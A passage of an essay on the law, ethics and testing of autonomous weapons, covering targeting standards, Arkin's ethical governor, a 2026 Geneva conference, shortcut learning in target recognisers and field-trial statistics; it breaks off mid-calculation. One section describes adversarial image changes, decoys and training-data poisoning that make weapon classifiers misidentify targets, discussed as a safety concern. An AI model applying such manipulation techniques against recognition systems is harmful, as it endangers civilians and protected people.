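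An infantryman who clears a trench can see that a wounded enemy has lost his weapon and can't defend himself, while a pilot strafing the same trench can't. The law judges each by the information reasonably available at the time. Wood extends this standard to autonomous weapons, so what the law requires depends on their sensors and their distance from the fighting. This seems to favor weapons that detect less. A munition that only receives radio signals can't detect a white flag flying over the radar it attacks, so perhaps nobody could blame its user for killing a crew that had surrendered. Wood answers that a weapon's limitations never excuse anyone, because they determine where people may use it. A weapon that guaranteed that no enemy soldier survived would be illegal, because the law forbids fighting on that basis.

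Wood tests his view with the example of a command centre in a city. It usually contains five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, as well as soldiers. The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone will probably shoot three to five of the civilians because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood stipulates that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths, so neither option is disproportionate. Since attackers must choose the less harmful of the available means, he concludes that using the bomb would normally be illegal and that the attacker must use the drone.

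Many people will feel that the drone is worse in one respect, because it picks out the cleaners and shoots them, whereas the bomb kills them because they are near a military objective. Wood answers that a drone isn't an agent, so it can't attack anyone in the legal sense. The attacker directs an attack at the command centre, and whatever the drone does afterwards is the execution of a process, like the flight of a shell.

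This answer relies on assumptions it doesn't prove. If the drone isn't an agent, its shots are the acts of the person who sent it. But those acts could count as one attack on a building or as thirty attacks on people, a few of whom were cleaners. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which doesn't settle how to count them.

How to count them matters even more when a weapon roams. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a mobile radar is equally likely to stop at any of twelve sites. A strike at the site beside the hospital would kill 24 patients, and a strike at any other would kill no civilians. If the launch is the attack, the planner expects

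24 / 12 = 2

civilian deaths, which the value of the radar may well justify. If the dive is the attack, there are eleven possible attacks that harm no civilians and one that kills 24 patients, which may be excessive. The weapon and its error rates are the same in both calculations. On either way of counting, the planner should exclude the hospital site if that is feasible, because the duty to take precautions applies even to a proportionate attack.

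If the duty falls on the users, commanders need verification to find out what the weapon does reliably, what it does badly, and in which situations it is likely to strike something protected. On Wood's view, no trial could show that a munition "satisfies distinction", because weapons don't do this on their own. In the argument about the command centre, the attacker knows about the mops and can estimate the number of mistaken shootings. Without that estimate, nobody could say that the drone was the less harmful choice.

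For a Harpy-type weapon, a planner would need a separate false alarm rate for each kind of civilian transmitter that might be operating in the area, such as a weather radar or an airport radar, and the number of each. The planner would also need a reliable figure for how far the weapon's fragments fly, because a weapon that never mistook a weather radar for a military one could still kill patients in a nearby hospital.

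Some legal requirements apply to the weapon itself. The Protocol prohibits attacks with any weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. Its Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Wood's standard is whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission, so a weapon that is unpredictable everywhere would fail it too. A cruder weapon than Harpy might pass a review for use on the open sea and still be illegal to release over a city.

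### Rules that need judgement

Armed forces might also want the weapon itself to check the radar's status and weigh the danger to the patients. Schieman doubts that a trained machine would learn exactly what the law requires, and describes three difficulties that any machine built to follow the law would face.

One problem, which Schieman calls the heterogeneity problem, is that legal rules differ greatly in kind. "Do not dive within 500 metres of these coordinates" is nearly as specific as a computer instruction, and anyone who understands it knows how to apply it. The duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians covers countless situations without listing any of them. Rules also differ in whether they forbid or permit an act, and a machine would have to handle them all.

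The semantic problem is that the rules are full of vague words. Article 57 requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses, which could be very strict or hardly a restriction at all, depending on the standard of reasonableness. Schieman compares the problem to telling his young son not to hit people. The rule has an implied exception, something like "unless they are physically harming you", but he can't state exactly when hitting someone would be justified.

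Rules also interact, which he calls the problem of global reasoning. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", but only a reader who knows how lawyers later interpreted this would find a ban on assassination in it. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. But in counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be helping the wounded, because fighters had used such vehicles to recover weapons. To decide whether to fire on one, a soldier has to know the purpose of both rules and what has been happening locally.

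Schieman doesn't claim that machines could never overcome these difficulties, and he wrote when ChatGPT was new. Language models have since become much better at interpreting vague rules and explaining how they conflict. This doesn't help a seeker that only measures pulses. Even a machine that could discuss proportionality as well as a military lawyer would still need information about the patients.

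In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser made the stronger claim that machines can't in principle replicate human moral judgement, because no list of rules captures it. Many moral philosophers agree that moral judgement isn't codifiable in this way, including some who believe in general principles, such as John Stuart Mill, who thought that every rule of conduct needs exceptions. Purves and colleagues mention several abilities that moral judgement might need instead of rules, such as moral imagination or perceiving a fact as a moral consideration, and they think robots can't have any of them.

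Purves and colleagues distinguish moral mistakes from empirical and practical ones. A munition would make an empirical mistake if it took an airport radar for a military one. It would make a practical mistake if it identified the right radar but missed and hit a hospital. It would make a moral mistake if it had all the facts right and flew perfectly but gave too little weight to the hospital's patients. Purves and colleagues accept that machines may eventually make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do.

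Purves and colleagues move rather quickly from "no list of moral rules" to "no program". A program is a list of instructions, but they needn't be moral rules. In a trained recogniser, the instructions multiply and add numbers, and nobody can translate them into a definition of a tank. If engineers can get software to recognise tanks without a definition, then the lack of a definition of wrongness doesn't prove that software couldn't recognise wrong acts. Recognising wrong acts might be much harder, not least because people agree more about which things are tanks than about which acts are wrong. Purves and colleagues could reply that a machine whose verdicts matched those of a good person would still lack imagination and moral perception. But they would then be objecting to how the machine reached its verdicts, which is the subject of their other argument.

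### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin wanted to judge military robots by comparing them with human soldiers. His book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) argues that the robots don't have to be perfect, because soldiers aren't. According to Schieman, Arkin cited a US Army survey that found permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture among soldiers returning from Iraq. A robot wouldn't shoot out of anger or fear, and it wouldn't need to protect itself. It might have better sensors than a soldier, and its designers could make it more cautious about harm to bystanders.

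Arkin's "ethical governor" was meant to keep such a robot within the law. He named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which stops the engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the weapon that would carry it out. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor checks that no prohibition in the laws of war applies and that the mission's orders require the shot. If either check fails, the robot doesn't fire. If both pass, the governor estimates the harm to bystanders for different weapons and firing positions, and looks for the least harmful way to achieve the purpose. In a simulation by Arkin's group, it stopped an unmanned aircraft from firing on enemy fighters who had gathered in a cemetery.

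A governor could stop the dive on the radar in the same way, but only if a sensor or a map had registered the hospital. Somebody would also have to supply numbers for the patients and the radar so that it could weigh one against the other. The governor thus automates a final check, using facts and values that come from elsewhere. One advantage over a trained network is that inspectors can read its rules.

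A fair comparison of robots with soldiers also requires the same conditions for both. Suppose that soldiers in a crowded town wrongly fire on 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles they meet, and a robot on a test range fires on 1 per cent. The robot may still be worse, because the range may have been much easier than the town. Schieman has a different doubt, and quotes a colleague's remark that machines "aren't even stupid". Soldiers who break the law can nearly always understand what it requires of them, and he regards this as a moral achievement even when they make poor use of it.

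Arkin's case rests on reducing total harm. Simpson and Müller defended autonomous weapons on other grounds in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They were answering the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that nobody could justly be blamed if such a weapon killed a civilian by mistake, because the programmers hadn't intended the death, the commander couldn't control the weapon, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Simpson and Müller replied that the weapons should be judged mainly by whether they redistribute risk fairly, and they think some could. A bridge can fall in a freak storm without anybody being to blame, as long as its builders met a fair standard of safety. On this view, the public should regulate how manufacturers design and make the weapons.

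A weapon can lower the total number of civilian deaths and still distribute the risk unfairly. A new munition might halve civilian deaths across a whole war but move much of the remaining risk onto people who live near radars, including the patients in the hospital. It would be preferable under Arkin's comparison. Simpson and Müller would first have to ask whether those people were bearing more than their fair share of the risk, particularly if the munition made soldiers safer by putting these civilians in greater danger.

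MacIntosh went further in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), arguing that laws should apply in the same way whatever the mood or prejudices of their enforcers, and that this is a reason to automate enforcement as far as possible, in war as well as in courts. He considers sending a legally competent robot into battle much like sending a soldier, since both involve delegating a task to something that one doesn't then directly control. The comparison works only if the robot is legally competent, and Schieman's three difficulties are reasons to doubt that it would be.

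The arguments of Arkin, Simpson and Müller, and MacIntosh all depend on autonomous weapons performing well, while some critics object because they predict that machines will misread people. Good enough evidence about the weapons' mistakes could settle that part of the dispute, and would also bear on whether machines can replicate moral judgement.

### Acting for the right reasons and respecting the target

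Suppose a munition attacked only when the best military lawyers, knowing all the facts, would approve. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think something would still be morally wrong with its decisions, because it couldn't make them for the right reasons.

Purves and colleagues illustrate this with a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. When a state whose soldiers are mostly of that ethnicity invades his country, he joins the army. He obeys every rule of war and kills only enemy combatants, but always out of hatred. Most people would find this disturbing, even though he does nothing that a better soldier wouldn't do. They also imagine a sociopath who follows the rules and feels nothing about the people he kills. They regard an autonomous weapon as similar to this sociopath, and think that a policy of deploying many such weapons resembles one of recruiting sociopaths.

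Purves and colleagues base their argument on what it takes to act for a reason. One common account requires a belief and a desire, and another requires a person to regard some fact as counting in favour of the act. They hold that an artificial system can't meet either requirement, so even if it always spares the patients, it can't be doing so because their lives matter.

An ordinary cruise missile doesn't act for reasons either, and few people object to it on that ground. Purves and colleagues reply that only an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill. They accept the awkward implication that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that doesn't apply to a mine that blows up whoever steps on it. They add that the discriminating mine would still be a moral improvement, because sparing civilians matters too.

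Wood's view suggests another reply. If an autonomous weapon only executes a process, it doesn't make a decision, so it can't make one for the wrong reasons. The reasons that count are those of the person who launched it, which may have been good. But the planner of the Harpy-type attack had a reason to destroy radars in general, and may never have thought about this radar or the people operating it. Someone troubled by this could keep a version of the objection without claiming that the weapon decides anything. That version would also apply to minefields and some artillery fire.

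Purves and colleagues think that, despite their objection, it could be right to use autonomous weapons if these made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Better performance can outweigh the objection without answering it. The objection would no longer apply if a machine really could care about the patients, even if it shot less accurately.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020) suggested that soldiers are bound by a kind of contract. Each gives up the right not to be killed, but only to other human combatants, who can understand the value of a human life. A soldier can't pass the permission to kill on to a machine that lacks this understanding. On this view, anyone who sends an autonomous weapon against the radar's crew breaks the contract and treats them with disrespect. Gisel similarly objects in Head Topics that weapons which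 target people reduce human beings to data.

The terms of this contract are hard to know because nobody explicitly agreed to them. Soldiers and sailors have faced mines for well over a century, which suggests either that they accept some risk of being killed by devices that can't think or that armies have been breaking the contract all along. Skerker and colleagues could accept the second possibility. Many conscripts, moreover, never agreed to give up anything. And some soldiers might prefer an enemy weapon that reliably detected a white flag to a frightened young soldier who missed it. That preference wouldn't refute the argument, since people can prefer the less dangerous of two wrongs, but it makes the disrespect seem less serious.

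No improvement in accuracy would answer this argument either, because it applies even to a machine that kills exactly the right people. But it is narrower than the other objections. If the radar were remotely controlled and had no crew, attacking it would disrespect no combatant, and the patients next door would need protection for reasons unrelated to any contract between soldiers.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

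States have been discussing these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, a group of government experts agreed on elements for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons without settling its legal force. The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews reported that it gave the experts two years to develop the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

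Around 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, which drew on Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a treaty, but they couldn't outvote the opponents because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes the Brazilian ambassador's complaint that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

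Some opponents obstructed the talks more than others. On the last scheduled day, participants described Russia as the main obstacle, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026). One diplomat said that only one delegation, which he didn't name, was still actively resisting the start of negotiations. Russia had objected to the presence of outside observers and then demanded many changes to the final text. Its procedural objections also forced organizers to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States had suggested in early October that negotiations last five years, though it rejected a binding treaty. Campaigners wanted a mandate to negotiate such a treaty within a year, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons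 Threat* (2026) set out before the conference.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The UN secretary-general had hoped for one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. In a statement that Anews quoted, it noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. That is many more than the hundred or so that wanted binding rules soon, perhaps because a state can support negotiating an instrument without agreeing that it should be binding.

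The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people would apply no matter how well the weapons performed, so it fits the argument from respect. A Harpy-type munition that attacks radars might fall under neither ban. The restrictions would then determine whether anyone could release it near a hospital.

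Performance does matter for the ban on unpredictable weapons. A state could defend a munition by showing that it behaved as expected in every trial. Wood would ask which mission it was predictable enough for, and regulators would have to ask how closely the trials resembled that mission. A hundred correct dives on a test range wouldn't reassure them much if every military radar there stood on a hilltop and every civilian one stood in a valley, because the munition might be telling them apart by terrain.

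## Right answers for the wrong reason

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training or test data but isn't what makes the answer right. A munition would be using one if it distinguished military radars from civilian ones by the hills they stood on. Seeker B used one when it classified warm vehicles as tanks. A shortcut gives correct answers as long as the pattern in the data holds, so users have little reason to look for it.

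Suppose engineers collect pictures of tanks and trucks to train a classifier. Crews often hide tanks among trees, so 95 per cent of the tank pictures show woodland, while 95 per cent of the truck pictures show road. One classifier uses only the background, and labels anything in woodland a tank and anything on a road a truck. Another uses only the vehicle's shape, and is right 95 per cent of the time whatever the background.

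| Test pictures | Background only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 95% | 95% |
| Half of each vehicle type on each background | 50% | 95% |
| Swapped: 95% of tanks on road, 95% of trucks in woodland | 5% | 95% |

Engineers usually keep some pictures out of training and test the classifier on those. This would catch a classifier that had merely memorised its examples, but not one that relied on the background, because the held-out pictures show the same woods and roads.

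A real classifier may use a bit of both. Say it goes by background in a random share *w* of the pictures and by shape in the rest, and let *p* be the share of test pictures whose background fits the usual pattern. Its accuracy is then

*wp* + 0.95(1 − *w*).

When *p* is 0.95, *w* cancels out and the classifier scores 95 per cent however much it relies on the trees. With balanced backgrounds, *p* is 0.5, and a classifier with *w* = 0.4 drops to 77 per cent. Testers can therefore use balanced backgrounds to measure *w*, which the ordinary test doesn't reveal, but they have to suspect the background first.

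### The network that learned the weather

The most famous example of such a shortcut probably never happened. In the usual story, researchers working for the US Army train a neural network, software that adjusts many numerical weights to fit examples, on photographs of woods with and without hidden tanks. The network correctly sorts every photograph they kept back for testing, but when the Pentagon takes new photographs, it does no better than chance. Somebody then notices that the photographer had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others in sunshine.

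*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay that collects versions of the story, finds that they differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American in some versions and Soviet in others, and they are photographed in sun about as often as under cloud. In one version, the photos differ because a laboratory developed two rolls of film differently, not because of the weather. None of the versions traces back to a report of the experiment.

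The most likely origin given in the essay is a question from an audience member. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier on a network that detected tanks. He suggested at the talk that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he didn't claim that anybody had checked. The talk may have concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who were recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. A report from that project describes a processing step that removes overall brightness, which would have prevented the network from using the shortcut Fredkin suggested. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, so he couldn't publish the results.

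The story is poor evidence, but the fault it describes is real. The essay argues that the fault is also less common than the story suggests, partly because engineers now train networks on brightened, darkened and shifted copies of each picture. These copies protect against a brightness shortcut but not a woodland one, since a darker picture of a tank among trees still shows trees. The essay itself cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent when they moved it from one photograph collection to another.

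One man remembered hearing the tank story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network. Armed forces really had trained animals to find targets, which raised the same question of whether they had learned to recognize the targets or something that appeared alongside them.

### The Soviet anti-tank dogs

*The Use of Combat Anti-Tank Dogs in the Red Army* (Szewczyk, 2026) describes how Soviet trainers fed dogs only underneath tanks or tracked tractors, so that a hungry dog would run beneath a tank in battle. The dog wore a saddle with about 12 kilograms of explosive and an upright wooden lever. When the dog crawled under a vehicle, the hull pushed the lever back and set off the charge.

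Tank Archives' *Let Slip the Dogs of War* (2014) translates a Soviet report of July 1941 that calls anti-tank dogs a viable weapon, based on trials in 1939 and 1940. In one trial, a dog destroyed an MS-1, an old Soviet tank, moving in second gear. A dog that ran to enemy tanks would have passed that trial, but so would one that ran to any tank, or only to Soviet ones.

The evidence is weak for the popular account that the dogs learned to find tanks by the smell of their fuel. In that account, which would be an example of a shortcut, the dogs trained on Soviet tanks that burned diesel, and in battle they ignored the unfamiliar smell of German petrol engines and went for their own side's vehicles. But many Soviet tanks of the time also ran on petrol, including the MS-1. The German general Erhard Raus, whose memoirs Szewczyk quotes, passed on reports that dogs had blown up Russian tanks, but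 he said they were running away from German fire and took shelter under the tanks. A frightened dog that runs back the way it came will find Soviet tanks there whatever they smell of. Anyone with a captured German tank could have tested the two explanations by parking it beside a Soviet one on a quiet field, seeing which tank the dogs approached, and repeating the test with the fuels swapped.

Further evidence that dogs turned back comes from a report dated 16 October 1941, under the name of a Captain Vinogradsky. It states that most of the dogs in one unit returned at once and tried to jump into the Soviet trenches, which caused six accidents. Nine others ran about the field and hid from the shelling in craters and gullies. German soldiers shot three. Perhaps four exploded near German tanks, but there is no proof that they destroyed any. Szewczyk warns that the researcher who published the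 report gave no archive reference for it. If the report is genuine, it describes a different kind of failure, because a dog terrified of gunfire may still recognise a tank.

Russian accounts credit the dogs with more than 300 German tanks, which Szewczyk calls a myth. Many of the vehicles were armoured carriers, and the dog units also fought with grenades, anti-tank rifles and incendiary bottles, whose results were often recorded as the dogs' work. Some successes may be real. One medal application credits a platoon with eight tanks and another vehicle on 17 May 1942, and describes the commander releasing dogs when the enemy was 20 to 40 metres away. Medal applications tend to exaggerate, but the tactic makes sense even for dogs that couldn't tell one army's tanks from another's, because at that distance the nearest tank was German.

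### What Skinner's pigeons were pecking at

The psychologist B. F. Skinner took more trouble to find out what his animals responded to. During the Second World War he trained pigeons to steer a gliding bomb called the Pelican. *Pigeons in a Pelican* (Skinner, 1960) describes how a lens in the bomb's nose projected an image of the ground onto a translucent plate, where a harnessed pigeon pecked at the target for occasional grain. Pecks in the middle of the plate kept the bomb on course. If the image drifted to one side, the pecks let more air through the valves on that side, and the pressure difference corrected the steering.

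Skinner's group taught a bird to peck at a figure and then showed it the same figure upside down, in other sizes and colours, and against other backgrounds. Changing the background is the balanced test from the woodland example. They also used carbon paper to record where the beak landed, which could show whether a bird was aiming at a ship or at something beside it. Skinner lists these checks but gives no results.

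A cruder check came by accident when B. F. Skinner demonstrated a pigeon to a committee of scientists in Washington and one of them blocked the projector's beam. The pigeon stopped pecking at once and resumed within a fraction of a second when the image came back, so it wasn't pecking out of habit or in response to noises in the room. But this didn't establish which part of the image mattered. The target was a pattern of white lines that bulldozers had cut into sandy soil in New Jersey, and a bird that pecked at any bright patch surrounded by dark vegetation would have done just as well in that demonstration.

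Skinner's design put three pigeons in the nose and followed the majority. If each bird independently goes wrong 10 per cent of the time, at least two go wrong together with a probability of

3(0.1)²(0.9) + (0.1)³ = 0.028,

or just under 3 per cent. But birds that have learned the same shortcut from the same pictures go wrong at the same moments, and then three are no safer than one. Skinner's group also worked out a way to punish a bird that disagreed with the other two, after which it would switch to their target. That kept the bomb from wavering between two ships, but it also made the birds' agreement worthless as evidence that they had picked the right one.

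The committee rejected the project. MIT Technology Review reports that it lost out to the Bat, a bomb that steered itself using the echoes of its own signals.

### Radar pictures with the vehicle cut out

MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, dates from the late 1990s, and researchers have used it for over 25 years to compare recognition software. Networks now identify about 99 per cent of its test images correctly. For *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a single-author preprint, Shaya (2026) removed the vehicle by blanking out the middle of every image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained networks on the frames. These networks identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

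The brightness of the ground helps reveal which type of vehicle is in an image. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured the average brightness of the ground around each type. Around the BTR-70, a troop carrier, it was 0.215 in the training images and 0.211 in the test images. Around the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft gun, it was 0.084 and 0.077. A network that learned to link brightness to vehicle type in training could use the same link in the test.

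Shaya's 73.3 per cent measures how well a network can identify a vehicle from the ground alone. It doesn't measure how much a network uses the ground when it can also see the vehicle, and networks that saw only the middle of the image scored 98.5 per cent. Shaya reports an earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues that tested this more directly, by hiding parts of the image from a network trained on whole images. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent without the ground, and to 27 per cent without the vehicle. These results are hard to interpret because the training set had no vehicles on a black background, and that unfamiliarity may explain some of the drop.

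Researchers therefore often use the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. Let *v* be the network's score for the right answer when only certain parts of the image are visible. With two parts, the vehicle *V* and the ground *G*, the credit due to the ground is the average of what it adds to a blank image and what it adds to the vehicle:

½[*v*(*G*) − *v*(blank)] + ½[*v*(*V* and *G*) − *v*(*V*)].

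Suppose a blank image scores 0.1, the ground alone 0.4, the vehicle alone 0.8 and the whole image 1.0. The ground contributes 0.25 and the vehicle 0.65, so the ground gets 28 per cent of the credit. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, made this calculation for six ordinary networks on MSTAR, counting the vehicle's shadow as a third part. The ground's share was between 24 and 44 per cent, and in two networks it exceeded the vehicle's. When they trained the same networks by a method designed to make them ignore the ground, its share fell below 10 per cent in all six. Engineers who know about this shortcut can therefore remove much of it.

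A larger network doesn't necessarily depend less on the ground. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) found that a network with 16.8 million adjustable weights depended on it more than one with 0.3 million. Shaya tried SARATR-X, a 2025 model already trained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched his ordinary network on whole MSTAR images and scored six points higher on images without a vehicle.

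Shaya also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. He trained networks on images from sandstone and bare soil, then tested them on images from a factory site, city streets and woodland.

| What the networks saw | New images of familiar scenes | Unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
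| Ground outside the square | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In unfamiliar scenes, the networks did better when some of the surroundings were cropped out, so the ground was misleading them. But cropping recovered only 8 of the 74 points they had lost, so the ground shouldn't be blamed for the whole fall. The cropped squares were 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle fitted a box of 45, so about two thirds of each square was still background. The echo from the vehicle itself may also change with its surroundings. Shaya's experiment can't separate these causes, but a user would experience the whole fall from 97 to 23 per cent.

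Networks can also use the viewing angle as a shortcut. Shaya trained networks on radar images of all 40 vehicle types taken looking down at 15 degrees, and added images taken at 60 degrees for only 30 of them. At 60 degrees, the networks recognised the other ten types 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when the training set had no 60-degree images at all. With the added images, the networks seem to have learned that a steep view meant one of the 30 types, and they labelled nearly nine tenths of the 60-degree images of the other ten as one of those 30. A munition may likewise mistake an ambulance for a vehicle in its library if the library doesn't include that ambulance. Shaya suggests passing an image to a human analyst when the library has nothing from a similar angle. A munition already in flight could abort instead.

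### Pictures altered to mislead

In all these cases the misleading pattern arose by accident. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) discusses patterns created deliberately. In experiments it cites, slight changes to images caused classifiers to label school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. Other researchers used a cheap projector to alter the light on a stop sign so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, and a classifier read the sign as a 30 mph speed limit.

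Like the woodland shortcut, these tricks work because the software relies on something other than what makes a bus a bus. But testers are unlikely to have the feature that made the software call the bus an ostrich on their list of features to vary, because it can't be named as easily as woodland. Amoroso and colleagues think that an enemy might use such changes to make a weapon attack its own side or something the law protects. An enemy with access to the training data might also add misleading examples to it, which would build a shortcut into the weapon before it left the factory.

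Testers can look for shortcuts with software that marks the parts of an image that decided the answer. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment that also misled this kind of software. The classifier correctly recognised a truck, but after a small alteration to the image, the software marked only the cloudy sky behind it. A tester would have looked for a fault that wasn't there. It would be more dangerous if the software marked the truck when the classifier was using the sky.

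Amoroso and colleagues conclude that a person should remain in control, since no person would mistake a school bus for an ostrich. This safeguard works only if the person can see the bus. Someone who sees only a label on a screen will be as wrong as the software, and they accept that systems that only advise people can be vulnerable in the same way.

### When a shortcut does no harm

People use shortcuts too. After German units encountered the anti-tank dogs, their army told soldiers to shoot every dog they saw. One veteran whom Szewczyk quotes thought that few of the dogs were armed, but he obeyed anyway. This rule for detecting mines had an enormous false alarm rate. The soldiers accepted it because a missed mine could destroy a vehicle and kill its crew.

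The soldiers, however, knew why they were shooting dogs. A joke guide for those going home on leave advised against it, pointing out that "German dogs in the worst cases bite, but they do not explode". Its readers could drop the rule when they crossed the border because they understood why it had worked in Russia. A classifier that relies on backgrounds doesn't understand its rule, and will apply it even on a road in peacetime. People don't always understand their rules either. In a story that may be apocryphal, American gunners in the 1991 Gulf War fired four or five times as much as they needed to at some Iraqi tanks, because they had learned from simulators that a destroyed tank bursts into flames. So the reply is fair, but it is a reason to test gunners for shortcuts as well, and doesn't make the munition any safer.

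Some shortcuts do no harm. Skinner repeats a tale that in the First World War, British submarines released food in the Channel until gulls learned to follow any submarine, so watchers on shore could spot one by the flock above it. Like the dogs with tanks, the gulls couldn't tell British submarines from German ones, but the watchers could find out where their own submarines were before anyone attacked. Nobody makes that check when a munition acts on its own recognition.

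A shortcut is safe only where the pattern behind it holds, and people can break the pattern without meaning to. Suppose an area contains 10 tanks and 100 civilian trucks, with 95 per cent of the tanks in woodland and 95 per cent of the trucks on roads. A weapon that treats every vehicle in woodland as a target will select, on average, 9.5 tanks and 5 trucks, so about two thirds of its targets will be tanks. If refugees then hide from aircraft under the trees, so that half of the trucks are in woodland, the weapon will select 9.5 tanks and 50 trucks, and about five out of six of its targets will be civilian.

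An enemy can break the pattern on purpose, and how easily depends on the feature. Moving a tank from a wood to a road is easy. Hiding one from a seeker that responds to heat would be harder, because a tank can't drive without heating its engine, although lighting a fire as a decoy is easy. Hiding a tank only wastes the attacker's munition, but a decoy next to a school or among the attacker's own vehicles can draw the munition toward them.

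Keeping the shortcut secret is unlikely to help for long. By January 1942, a few months after the first dogs appeared, the German army had printed a guide describing the saddle, the lever and the charge, based on captured equipment and prisoners' accounts. An enemy facing the background reader could discover the shortcut without capturing one, if its crews noticed that the munitions kept flying past tanks on the road and diving on trucks in the woods.

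## What field trials can show

An army would rather find such a shortcut in its own trials than in combat. But munitions are unusually hard to test, because a full trial, from launch to impact, destroys them. A soldier can fire a rifle a hundred times on a range and then take the same rifle to war, but a missile fired in war has never made an attack before. Evidence about it has to come from other copies, or from trials that stop short of the attack.

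### Testing a weapon that works only once

Inspectors can fire a sample from each production lot and judge the rest by the results. Suppose a lot of 500 munitions includes 10 with faulty batteries, and inspectors fire 20 at random. There is a 66 per cent chance that they pick none of the faulty ones, so the lot will usually pass. They would almost certainly notice a fault that affected half the lot.

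Sampling works for faults that vary from one munition to the next, but every munition in the lot carries the same recognition software. If the software treats hot lorries as tanks, as seeker B did, all 500 have the fault, and inspectors will find it only if they put a hot lorry on the range.

Engineers can also run captive-carry tests, in which they mount a live seeker under an aircraft and fly it over targets without releasing it. The seeker records what it would have attacked. One flight can cover dozens of vehicles, and engineers can fly the same seeker again the next day in the rain. But because the pilot steers, these tests can't show how errors compound. In a real attack, a small early error turns the munition slightly, which changes the seeker's view and may lead to a larger error. Captive carry also leaves out the last seconds of a dive, when the target fills the picture and there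 is least time to abort.

Engineers test those seconds by firing a complete munition with instruments in place of the explosive. The instruments radio back the seeker's picture and the movements of the fins. The test still usually uses up the munition, and the substitute warhead can make the results misleading. Before the Second World War, the US Navy tested its Mark 14 torpedo with a practice warhead that was more buoyant than the real one. This was one reason the torpedo ran about ten feet too deep in combat and often passed underneath its target.

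Simulation is the cheapest substitute. Engineers can feed artificial scenes to the software, or mount the real seeker on a moving table in front of a projected scene. They can change one feature at a time, such as the temperature of a lorry, and repeat the attack a million times. But the simulation contains only what its makers put into it, so if they don't know that wet netting changes a tank's radar echo, they can't discover it by running more simulations.

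Testers also have to decide how to score the runs. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) considers simulations that test military decisions in far more scenarios than people could judge one by one. It assumes that acceptable measures of ethical harm already exist, and proposes weighting each measure by how it varies across the simulated situations. Casualties would then get less weight if they were high in every scenario. That makes some sense for choosing between plans, since harm that is the same under every plan can't favour any of them. It would be a bad way to decide whether a weapon is safe, because a weapon that kills many civilians in every scenario should fail.

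Simulations and live firings are more useful in combination. Before each live firing, engineers can write down what their simulation predicts. If twenty varied firings all go as predicted, the engineers have some reason to trust the simulation in similar conditions, though not in snow if all twenty took place in summer.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that a munition fails in a fixed share *p* of attacks, and that the trials are independent, so that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. The probability that *n* trials all succeed is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

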